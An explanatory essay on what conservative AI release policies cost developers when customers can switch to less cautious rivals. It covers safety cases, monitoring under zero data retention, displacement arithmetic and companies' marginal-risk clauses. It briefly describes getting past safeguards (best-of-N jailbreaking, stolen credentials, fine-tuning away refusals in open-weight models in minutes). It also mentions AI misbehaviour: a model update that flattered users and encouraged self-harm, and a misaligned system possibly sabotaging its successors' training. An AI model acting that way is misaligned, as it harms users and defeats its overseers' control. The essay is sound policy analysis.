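# What cautious AI safety measures cost when rivals deploy freely

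## What is conservative assurance, and why can it cost a developer customers?

Companies that build large AI models release them in two main ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly sell access, which means customers send requests to a model running on computers that the company or a cloud partner controls. Others, such as the Chinese company Z.AI, publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its answers. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, which is called an open-weight model.

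Either way, the developer must judge beforehand whether release is safe, and may learn little afterwards about whether it was right. A developer practises conservative assurance when it bases its safety argument on restrictions it fixed in advance, without counting on noticing harm later. Customers who dislike the restrictions can move to a rival that has none, and the world may then be no safer than before. This movement is called displacement, and most of the disagreement about cautious release is over how much of it happens.

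### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power, defence and the car industry have relied on safety cases for six decades, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which led critics to doubt that following design rules made a system safe. Under this method, a system counts as unsafe until its developer's argument shows otherwise.

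Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", which in their sketch for an AI model is a yearly chance below one in ten million that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is the reasoning for why the model meets that objective, and the evidence supports it with test results and reports from outside experts who attacked the model. The scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds, including who can reach the model and which safeguards are running. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm, such as refusals, classifiers that screen requests, access limits, monitoring and protection of the weights. A case written for a monitored service therefore does not cover the same model once its weights are on the internet.

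The easiest argument to make is inability, meaning that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone tried to use it for one. In *Safety cases at AISI*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute thought this was enough for risks such as irreversible loss of human control, because the models of the time were too weak. The argument has become harder to make in at least one domain. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that three leading developers strengthened their protections in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon. Once inability is in doubt, the safety case has to rely on safeguards, and someone has to show that they work against real users.

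### Why a clean record proves little

In many industries, much of the evidence that a product is safe comes from its record of use. If an aircraft type flies for years without a crash, its maker has good evidence that it is safe, because crashes rarely go unnoticed. A clean record is weaker evidence for an AI model, because misuse is easy to miss.

Hearing of no harm is better evidence of safety when the developer is more likely to learn of harm that occurs. Suppose each use of a model has a chance *x* of contributing to serious harm, the developer learns of any harm with probability *d*, and there are *n* independent uses. The chance of hearing nothing is (1 − *dx*)^*n*. With 100,000 uses and a harm rate of one in 10,000, about ten harmful uses should occur. A developer that notices every harm would hear nothing only about once in 22,000 runs, so hearing nothing would be strong evidence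 that the rate is lower. A developer that notices one harm in a hundred would hear nothing 90% of the time. A developer that notices none would hear nothing whatever the harm rate, so it would learn nothing about the rate.

Reliability engineers face a version of this problem. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) asked how confident a cautious assessor can be in safety-critical software that has passed every test. In one of their examples, the software passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is sure that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 21,000. If the assessor instead gives a 0.35% prior probability to the results being positively correlated (perhaps because all the tests were easy), the same record supports only a failure rate below 1 in 10. Salako and Zhao add that the assessor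 must use other evidence to rule out further pessimistic explanations, including a detector that misses true failures. Their examples are nuclear plants and self-driving cars, where people usually notice failures, but AI developers have at least three reasons to expect a faulty detector.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, accept that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer observe use, detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. They suggest indirect signals, such as watching modified copies on public hosting sites, but concede that these do not fully make up for the lost monitoring. Even when the developer learns of a problem, it cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open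 Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

Contracts can also require zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider keeps no record of prompts or answers after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this for ordinary confidentiality reasons. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that still examine each interaction under ZDR, but only one at a time. The company was then testing a way to examine several together without its staff seeing the content.

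Some misuse shows only across many requests, so a developer that looks at one request at a time can miss it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of tasks that look ordinary on their own. Most customers who ask for ZDR are probably respectable firms with no wish to attack anyone, but attackers can still gain access to such firms' accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse the company has seen involved stolen credentials of business customers.

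Field evidence exists for common harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence on AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks as strong, with many incidents on record. For catastrophic risks, it finds limited real-world exposure and evidence that comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. Developers therefore have the least field evidence on the harms that worry them most, and they cannot wait for more to accumulate.

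### Three restrictions that stand in for the record

A developer that withholds a model's weights can argue that its safeguards will stay in place and that it can withdraw the model if they fail. This protection is far from complete, since attackers get past the safeguards of closed models too. But a user who has the weights can switch off any external filter and train the model to stop refusing requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that current tamper-resistance methods can be undone in minutes with dozens of training examples.

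A developer that refuses unmonitored deployment can argue that serious misuse would probably leave a trace it could find. A deployment is unmonitored when the developer cannot review activity across requests and over time, as with downloaded weights and ordinary ZDR contracts. In the arithmetic above, this restriction raises *d*. It does not directly change *x*, but a developer that sees an attack can close the account, and some attackers will stay away if they expect that.

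A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed, and the capability margin is the gap between that threshold and the model's measured ability. Keeping a margin lets the developer argue that the model stays below the threshold even if tests underestimated its ability or users later improve it. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the margin allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and supporting software, plus some further training. When developments use up that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case. Tse and colleagues want a larger margin for open-weight models, because the relevant ability is whatever a well-funded team could extract by retraining the model.

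These restrictions serve somewhat different purposes, and a developer can adopt one without the others. A company might keep its weights private and still sell ZDR access to its strongest model. It could then withdraw the model, but it would lack much of the information it needs to decide when to do so.

### What the restrictions cost, and whom

Lost sales are the most visible cost. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic found many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models that came with data retention, and softened its rule within months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, says that extra months of testing can also lose a developer market share to less cautious competitors. Keeping a capability margin can have the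 same effect if it means holding back a model that is ready to sell.

Safeguards also catch harmless requests. A biology student and a would-be poisoner may ask similar questions, and a classifier strict enough to stop the poisoner will sometimes stop the student. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it sent some queries on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The company said this affected under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Some of those sessions were presumably dangerous, so the share in which a harmless request was diverted is lower. But diverted requests could make up a large share of a security researcher's or chemist's work, and these customers will feel the restriction far more than the average customer does.

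Running classifiers on traffic and testing models for longer also increase computing costs, though developers can limit them. Anthropic (2026) describes a plan in which a small, cheap model scans conversations and triggers a stronger one only when something looks suspicious.

Withholding weights also limits research access. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, so customers who can only send requests cannot do it. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, allowed independent safety research on a system near the frontier. A developer that keeps its weights private loses some of that free scrutiny, and outside researchers may have to study older or weaker systems.

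Finally, a developer that loses customers also loses influence. A company with few customers has less money for safety research and a weaker voice when governments and industry bodies write standards. This loss is the hardest to measure. It is also the easiest to invoke, because a company can cite it in favour of almost any product it wants to sell.

The developer's losses sometimes overstate the loss to society. If a bank moves its contract to an equally careful provider, the first provider loses revenue and the public loses next to nothing. But when a model refuses a student's harmless question, the student loses out whoever sells the model. Lost research access mostly affects people outside the company. Many of the benefits of caution also go to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a standard market failure in which the people harmed by AI are often third parties,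 such as the victims of fabricated intimate images, and the developer bears only part of the resulting losses. A restriction that prevents such harm can be well worth having for society and still lose money for the company that adopts it.

But if customers leave for a provider with weaker safeguards, the developer loses business over a restriction that hasn't made the public safer and may have made it less safe.

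### Does restraint remove harm or move it?

Defenders of restraint argue that a developer that does not release a dangerous capability is not a source of it. Some users will not look for a substitute, and others will find only a worse one. Defenders add that careful companies set a standard. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with one by late 2025. Anthropic's example does not fully explain that growth, because sixteen companies had meanwhile promised to publish such frameworks ahead of an international summit in 2025. But when one company already has a working policy, it is harder for others to claim that such a policy is impossible.

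Sceptics reply that demand remains when one supplier refuses to meet it. The clearest statement of their case also comes from Anthropic, whose *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops its earlier promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened, so the argument is a forecast. It also suits the company's interests, though that does not prove it wrong. A related view is that a developer should answer only for its marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to a stated baseline, such as the models rivals already offer.

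The defenders reply that relaxing a restriction also sets an example. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the governance institute GovAI welcomed the new policy's candour about constraints but worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Displacement works differently for each kind of harm, so neither side can be right about all of them. Misuse is deliberate harm by a person who uses the model as a tool. Attackers choose their tools, so a restriction may achieve little if they can escape it by switching provider, but it may achieve a lot if it covers the only model good enough for the job. Accidents are harms that nobody intended, as when a model gives a clinician unsafe advice or a flaw in one popular model spreads to every product built on it. Here the users are not looking for weak safeguards, and the effect of displacement depends on whether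 the model they end up with is more or less reliable than the one they left.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, who cannot reliably correct or stop it. Customers' choice of supplier affects this risk less than it affects the others. Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage by a misaligned system to be mainly inside the big AI companies, where models could tamper with the training of their successors. A bank that changes supplier does not move that danger to the new supplier, though its money may help fund the next model at a company that monitors its systems less closely.

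## When does a restriction lower total risk, and when does it only move users?

Restricting a model reduces the harm done by users who stay, but the developer has no control over the models that other users leave for. Total harm can therefore rise or fall, and a short calculation shows what determines the result.

### The calculation

Suppose a developer has *N* users, each with a chance *a* of causing serious harm in a year, by accident or on purpose. Expected harm is *N* × *a*. The developer then adds a restriction, and a share *s* of the users leaves.

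Those who stay cause harm at a lower rate, *a′*, so they account for *N*(1 − *s*)*a′*. Of those who leave, a share *d* moves to a rival, where the harm rate is *b*. (The letter *d* now stands for diversion, not detection.) They account for *N* × *sdb*. The remaining leavers give up on AI for this purpose and do no further harm with it. *N* appears in every term, so it cancels, and total harm falls if

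(1 − *s*)*a′* + *sdb* < *a*

In an invented example, a developer has 1 million ordinary users and expects 10 harms a year. A restriction cuts the rate to 4 per million, but 20% of users leave, and 80% of those go to a rival with a rate of 20 per million. The 800,000 who stay now cause 3.2 harms a year, and so do the 160,000 who switch to the rival. The total falls from 10 to 6.4, even though the rival's product is twice as dangerous as the developer's was before the restriction.

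The reduction in harm is (1 − *s*)(*a* − *a′*) + *s*(*a* − *db*). The first term is the gain from users who stay, which is 4.8 harms here. The second term is the effect of users who leave, which is a loss of 1.2 because they used to cause 2 harms and now cause 3.2. The loss would cancel the gain only if the rival's rate reached 42.5 per million, more than four times the developer's old rate. So a restriction that works well on the users who stay can still lower total harm when the rival is fairly unsafe, provided that most users stay.

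Harm on the developer's service falls by 6.8, but 3.2 of that reappears at the rival, so total harm falls by only 3.6. Climate economists call the equivalent shift in emissions "carbon leakage." A company that counts only its own incidents will overstate what its caution achieved, in this case by almost a factor of two.

### Where the leavers go

Competition authorities call *d* the diversion ratio. The US Department of Justice's *Evaluating Competition Among Firms* defines it as the fraction of the sales one product loses, after a change in its terms, that goes to a second product. Officials use it to judge mergers. If two firms merge and raise the price of one product, the merged firm keeps the customers who switch to the other, so a high ratio means the merger makes a price rise more tempting. A stricter filter or a new rule on data retention would also count as a change in terms.

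The Department of Justice calls the share of leavers who go to any of a group of rivals the aggregate diversion ratio, or recapture rate. The group's average harm rate depends on which rivals the leavers choose. Suppose that half of the leavers in the example go to a rival with a harm rate of 8 per million, lower than the original product's was, and 30% go to one with a rate of 40. The total is still 6.4. Most of the people who switched are safer than before, but the minority at the worse rival account for three quarters of the leavers' harm.

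Estimating *d* is hard because a product has no single diversion ratio, as Conlon and Mortimer (2021) show in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*. Each customer's chance of choosing a given substitute doesn't depend on why they left, but different changes drive out different customers, so the average chance differs. Using data on car sales, Conlon and Mortimer compared the buyers who leave after a small price rise with all the buyers who would have to choose again if a model disappeared. Using the second group to estimate the first understated the share who give up on buying a car by around 30%. If AI customers behave similarly, surveying them about where they would go if a service closed will overstate how many a mild restriction sends to rivals.

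Conlon and Mortimer assume that the change makes the product no more attractive to anyone, which is reasonable for a price rise but may not hold for a safety restriction. Some buyers may prefer a supplier that monitors closely, so a restriction may attract some customers while repelling others. If the new customers come from a more dangerous product, total harm falls by more than the formula implies.

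*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, estimates how demand for one AI product responds to the price of another. It uses 27 weeks of data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one interface. A 10% rise in one product's price raised demand for a typical product in the same group, open-weight or proprietary, by about 1.3%, and for a typical product in the other group by less than 0.1%. This suggests that customers who leave one proprietary model mostly move to another proprietary model.

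But these customers were reacting to prices. A hospital that leaves over data retention may want to run a model on its own computers, which would favour an open-weight model. Lisk also had to assume the size of the market outside the platform, so the thesis is better evidence on where switchers go than on how many people stop altogether.

### Deliberate misusers

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to use the model for an attack. Without the restriction, 1% of them succeed each year, which makes 10 expected successes. With it, only 0.1% of those who keep using the model succeed. But the restriction blocks what these people came for, so 90% of them leave for a rival's model, where 1% succeed. The 100 who stay account for 0.1 expected successes and the 900 who leave account for 9. The restriction cuts the success rate on the developer's model by a factor of ten,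 but it lowers the total only from 10 to 9.1.

If the rival's success rate is 2%, the total rises to 18.1. The restriction breaks even at a rival rate of 1.1%, barely above the developer's old rate, whereas for ordinary users the rival's rate could be more than four times the developer's before the total rose. But if no rival's model is good enough for the attack, the rival's rate is close to zero and the same restriction prevents 99% of the successes. So for misuse, the effect of a restriction depends almost entirely on what the next-best available model can do.

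A developer usually serves both groups and can't tell them apart. Together they cause 20 harms before the restriction. Afterwards they cause 15.5 if misusers succeed 1% of the time at the rival, and 24.5 if misusers succeed 2% of the time. The misusers' success rate at the rival therefore determines whether the total rises or falls, even though they make up fewer than one in 200 of the people leaving and nobody would notice them in the customer statistics. These totals treat both kinds of harm as equally serious. A successful attack is probably much worse than a typical accident, which would make the misusers matter even more.

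The figure of 18.1 is somewhat suspect, though, because if misusers are twice as likely to succeed at the rival, we would expect them to have been there already.

Suppose attackers know the success rates and care only about success. Then any who still use the careful developer's model must be at least as likely to succeed with it as with the rival's, so *b* is no higher than *a*. In that case, the restriction cannot increase total harm, whatever the values of *s* and *d*. This condition can hold even if the rival has weaker safeguards, because its model may also be weaker, and an attacker needs a model that both complies with the request and is capable enough to help.

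An increase therefore requires that some misusers were badly informed or chose their provider for other reasons, both of which are plausible. When 99% of attempts fail anyway, it is hard to learn from experience which provider is better. An attacker with a stolen business account gets whichever provider the victim used. A refusal could also prompt someone to look around and discover the better tool. The rival's model may also improve after a misuser has chosen a provider, making that choice out of date.

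The 1,000 excludes attackers who compared providers at the start and never used the careful developer's model. A restriction has no direct effect on them.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes a similar distinction when modelling the decision to publish weights. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Opportunistic adversaries use what is easy to get, so restrictions mostly affect them. If a state already has an adequate substitute, withholding one more model doesn't change its abilities, so the case for withholding has to rest on the opportunists and on the chance of irreversible damage. That case must be weighed against the benefits lost to legitimate users, including the people who defend against the state.

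Opportunists may greatly outnumber sophisticated attackers but would fail at anything difficult, so it is hard to say which group should carry more weight in an estimate of total risk. A developer cannot safely assume that every misuser is sophisticated, which would make restrictions pointless, or that every misuser is an opportunist, which would make displacement hardly matter.

### Lost benefits

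The formula measures only harm, so a person who stops using AI counts as a pure gain. In the first example, 40,000 people stop using AI, which lowers expected harms by 0.4. By this standard, a developer would do best to shut down, provided its customers stopped using AI instead of switching to a rival.

Putting a price on harm lets us compare the harms avoided with what users lose. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each harm costs society $100,000. The 3.6 harms avoided are then worth $360,000, or $9 for each person who stopped. If losing the model costs those people more than $9 a year on average, the restriction isn't worth having. At $10 million per harm, the figure is $900, and the restriction looks much better. Both figures still overstate the case for the restriction, because they leave out the wrongful refusals that people who stay will face and the loss to people who switch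 to their second choice.

Some of the lost use would have reduced harm. A volunteer who maintains widely used software might have used the model to find a security flaw before an attacker did. In Commey's model, the value of such use can change which policy is best. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions about adversaries, defenders, benefits and losses. Controlled access, in which the developer keeps the weights private, was the best policy in 31.5% of cases in the quarter of the range where wider release had the smallest benefits, and in 6.5% of cases in the quarter where the benefits were largest. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't estimates of how often control is right. They do show that someone who gets the speed of displacement right can still choose the wrong policy by misjudging the benefits.

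### Harms that need only one success

Expected harm is a sensible measure when ten harms are ten times as bad as one. It can be misleading when the first successful attempt causes most of the damage, as with the release of a pandemic pathogen.

If 1,000 independent misusers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one succeeds is above 99.99%. After the restriction, with 900 of them at the rival, the probability is still about 99.99%, although the expected number of successes falls by 9%. Even if the rival adopted the same restriction and everyone's chance dropped to 0.1%, the probability of at least one success would be 63%.

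A restriction reduces the risk of this kind of harm most when few people attempt it, or when the rival's model is also hard to misuse. With 10 misusers, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% without the restriction. It falls to 8.7% if nine of them leave for a rival with the same 1% success rate, and to 1% if both companies restrict.

### Switching takes time

The formula compares risk before a restriction with risk after users have finished moving, so it leaves out the transition. Suppose the 900 misusers who leave take six months to get started at a rival where 2% succeed each year, and until then succeed at the restricted rate. The first year then produces about 9.6 successes, slightly fewer than the original 10, and the total rises to 18.1 in the second year. If defenders can use the first year to fix the weakness attackers hoped to exploit, the restriction may have been worthwhile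 despite the later increase.

Most business customers don't seem to switch AI providers quickly. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already had. But these figures describe ordinary conditions, and customers could switch faster if a restriction blocked an important task.

The same source reports that companies more often add a provider than replace one, so it is hard to say when a customer has left. A bank can keep its account with the careful developer and send only the blocked requests elsewhere. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that most firms using several models still put over 90% of their usage through one of them. The small remainder could carry much of the risk if it contains the requests the main provider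 refuses. So *s* should be a share of the risky use, because a count of closed accounts may greatly understate how much of that use has moved.

Delay also affects people who would use the model for good. Commey assumes, for illustration, that a sophisticated adversary needs on average about 1.05 years to find a substitute for a withheld model and that a typical defender needs about 1.43 years. Under these assumptions, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after a year, so the restriction would still be holding back a larger share of defenders. Most opportunists, who rarely look for a substitute, would still not have one. With some other search times, defenders would find substitutes before adversaries.

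### Rivals react

The formula also takes the rival's harm rate as fixed. Suppose that the rival in the first example has a million users of its own and decides to loosen its safeguards to attract more of the leavers, and its rate rises from 20 per million to 24. Its existing users then cause 4 additional harms and the new arrivals cause 0.64. That more than wipes out the 3.6 that the restriction had saved. If the rival instead copies the restriction and its rate falls to 16, the total saving more than doubles, to 8.24. A modest change in the rival's conduct can therefore outweigh everything that happens to the people who switch, because it affects all the rival's customers. (Lost revenue may also change the pace at which each company develops new models, which is a separate effect.)

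The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has some evidence for the pessimistic version. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, and that some cite what competitors do. Its reviewers fear a race to the bottom. However, weaker promises don't necessarily lead to a higher rate of harm, and the companies may have left their everyday safeguards unchanged.

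### How much do developers differ?

The value of *b* relative to *a* matters in every example above, so it would be useful to know how much more dangerous one company's models are than another's. The broadest public comparison is probably the index published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including completed surveys from five of them. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades.

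The table gives the overall score, where 4.3 is an A+, and the grade for current harms. The next two columns show results from two Stanford safety benchmarks. HELM Safety covers risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination, and AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse. A perfect score on either is 1.

| Company | Overall score | Current harms | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | Publishes its best model's weights |
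|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | 0.96 | 0.86 | No |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 0.97 | 0.93 | No |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 0.87 | 0.77 | No |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | No result | No result | No |
| Z.AI | 0.88 | C− | 0.81 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | 0.98 | 0.86 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.87 | 0.77 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | 0.80 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.67 | 0.40 | Yes |

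The top three companies document their tests for dangerous abilities and have published safety frameworks, while four of the nine have no framework. The letter grades rank the companies, but the difference between two grades doesn't correspond to a fixed number of injuries or attacks, so the ratio of Anthropic's 2.66 to Mistral's 0.33 doesn't mean that a user who switches becomes eight times as dangerous.

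The overall score gives equal weight to six areas, including governance and information sharing, and most of what the experts graded isn't harm. A company with good safeguards and a secretive legal department would therefore score badly. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to take companies' official reports as truthful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited.

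The benchmarks rank the companies differently from the overall grades, so which company counts as the dangerous rival depends on the harm in question. Alibaba has the best HELM Safety result and Z.AI has the best AIR-Bench result, but both have a D− overall. On a test of hazardous virology questions, where a lower score is better, Anthropic's model scored 42 and xAI's scored 44, although xAI failed overall. OpenAI's scored 84, and the other five models tested scored 98 or more.

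Benchmark results don't measure how often models cause harm. A model can fail a test question without anyone being hurt, and the index describes serious real-world harms involving companies whose models test well. Testing the published version of an open-weight model also reveals little about a copy that someone has retrained to stop refusing requests. The index lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for the best models of DeepSeek, Z.AI or Mistral.

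The index considers lawsuits and other reported cases, such as deaths that families blame on chatbots. Raw counts of these incidents are hard to compare, because a company with many users will have more incidents than a small one with the same rate, and a famous company will attract more reporters and lawyers. Estimating *a* and *b* from incidents would require the number of users at each company, preferably split by what they were trying to do. Even then, *b* should be the rate among people who switch, who may not resemble the rival's existing customers.

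For deliberate misuse, a human uplift trial comes closest to the right measurement. It compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model. The index's reviewers found that no company had run one on the flagship model they assessed. One reviewer also warned that companies present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. If so, *b* is close to *a* for those risks, and a restriction that drives misusers to a rival would neither lower nor raise total risk by much.

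In a test of whether attackers can manipulate AI agents, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models scored 45 and 42, where lower is better, while models from xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral scored 90 or 91. If test failures were proportional to harm, despite the problems above, the second group would be about twice as dangerous. A restriction would then still make the ordinary users in the first example safer overall, even if some moved to one of those rivals. For the misusers, a rival that dangerous would be well past the break-even point, so the restriction would raise total risk.

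## Should a developer judge its risk against what rivals already offer?

If misusers do just as well with a rival's model, a developer's restrictions prevent few of their attacks. For this reason, some AI companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards when a rival's are weaker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks took rivals' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

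### One model, four answers

Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a model, or from all models together. A model's marginal risk can be large or small, depending on the developer's baseline. Suppose that 20% of novices, an invented figure, can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a new model's help.

| Baseline | Success rate at the baseline | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only books and web search | 2% | 18 points |
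| Models available in 2023 | 6% | 14 points |
| The developer's own previous model | 15% | 5 points |
| A rival's current model | 19% | 1 point |

Comparing risk against a world without AI captures all the risk that AI has added, but it requires reconstructing a world that no longer exists. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small company. It estimates each factor first as if attackers had no significant help from AI, then as if every attacker used AI fully. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the same approach and takes the baseline estimates mainly from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. It notes that loss of control has no such baseline. Without AI there is no system to lose control of, so the marginal risk equals the total risk.

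A baseline set at a past date is easier to reconstruct and stays fixed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to comply with Californian and EU law, compares the help a model gives a novice weapon-maker with the help available from 2021 tools. Comparing a new model with the developer's previous one is useful for deciding whether to repeat safety work, but a series of such comparisons can miss a slow rise in risk.

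Comparing a new model with the rival's current one is the best way to predict what one more release would change today, but a poor way to judge whether the result is acceptably safe. In the example, the new model raises the share of novices who can complete the task by only one percentage point, but that share is now one in five.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours using marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but recommends expressing the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. It also discusses whether a baseline should include the models that rivals are expected to release. Including them could let each company behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

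Comparing a model's risk with that of rivals' models has a practical advantage, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a new AI system with the process it will replace when nobody knows how often either gets the right answer. But a bank stops using its old fraud checks when it replaces them, whereas a rival's model stays in use after an AI company releases its own. Even an equally safe new model can therefore add to the total risk.

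### From open weights to rivals' safeguards

The method entered AI policy through the debate over open-weight models. A test may show that a model can explain a dangerous technique without showing whether people could learn it just as well from a search engine. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a framework for assessing how much risk open models add.

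*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. An assessor first specifies the threat, for example a gang that sends fraudulent emails to pensioners. The assessor next establishes how much of this fraud happens without open models, and how well existing defences such as spam filters cope with it. The last three steps are to look for evidence that open models add to the fraud, consider how hard the extra fraud would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

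When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to establish the marginal risk. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out that the framework's six steps also set no exact criteria for the assessment. When evidence is thin, the result depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. A model that nobody has studied properly could pass the six steps, which require evidence that it adds risk, but fail a safety case, in which the developer must provide evidence that it is safe.

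In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) found that companies applying the idea did not consistently specify which of two baselines they meant. A pre-AI baseline is a world with, for example, only 2023-level technology, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found companies comparing their models variously with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

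### What the companies' policies allow

The table is based on the policies that Williams and colleagues compared in October 2025, with Google DeepMind's entry updated from its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company and date of policy | Comparison with other models | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Another developer has passed a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own, while acknowledging the overall risk and urging the US government to regulate |
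| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could adjust its own under four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards | The company may judge that its own release adds little misuse risk |
| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophe would not occur without this particular model | Only then does the model reach the "critical" threshold |
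| Microsoft, February 2025 | The model adds ability beyond current tools, including open-weight models | This affects how dangerous Microsoft judges the model to be |
| Amazon, February 2025 | The model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools | This affects whether the model reaches a threshold |

Anthropic and OpenAI openly reserved the right to weaken safeguards they would otherwise require. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make their comparisons earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. These comparisons are harder for outsiders to notice, because a company that never requires a safeguard has nothing to announce when it goes without one. It is also unclear whether Amazon's phrase "existing tools" includes rivals' models.

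Read literally, Meta's test would place two companies' equally capable models below the threshold even though either model would be enough for an attack. The attack would still occur if either model were removed, so neither is essential. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test in practice.

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. It covers models with High capability, which significantly increases existing dangers, or Critical capability, which creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires if it meets these conditions:

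1. It rigorously confirms that another developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards.
2. It assesses that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. Even outside the clause, OpenAI's internal safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds whenever they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions don't apply to this routine comparison, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, with some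 redactions.

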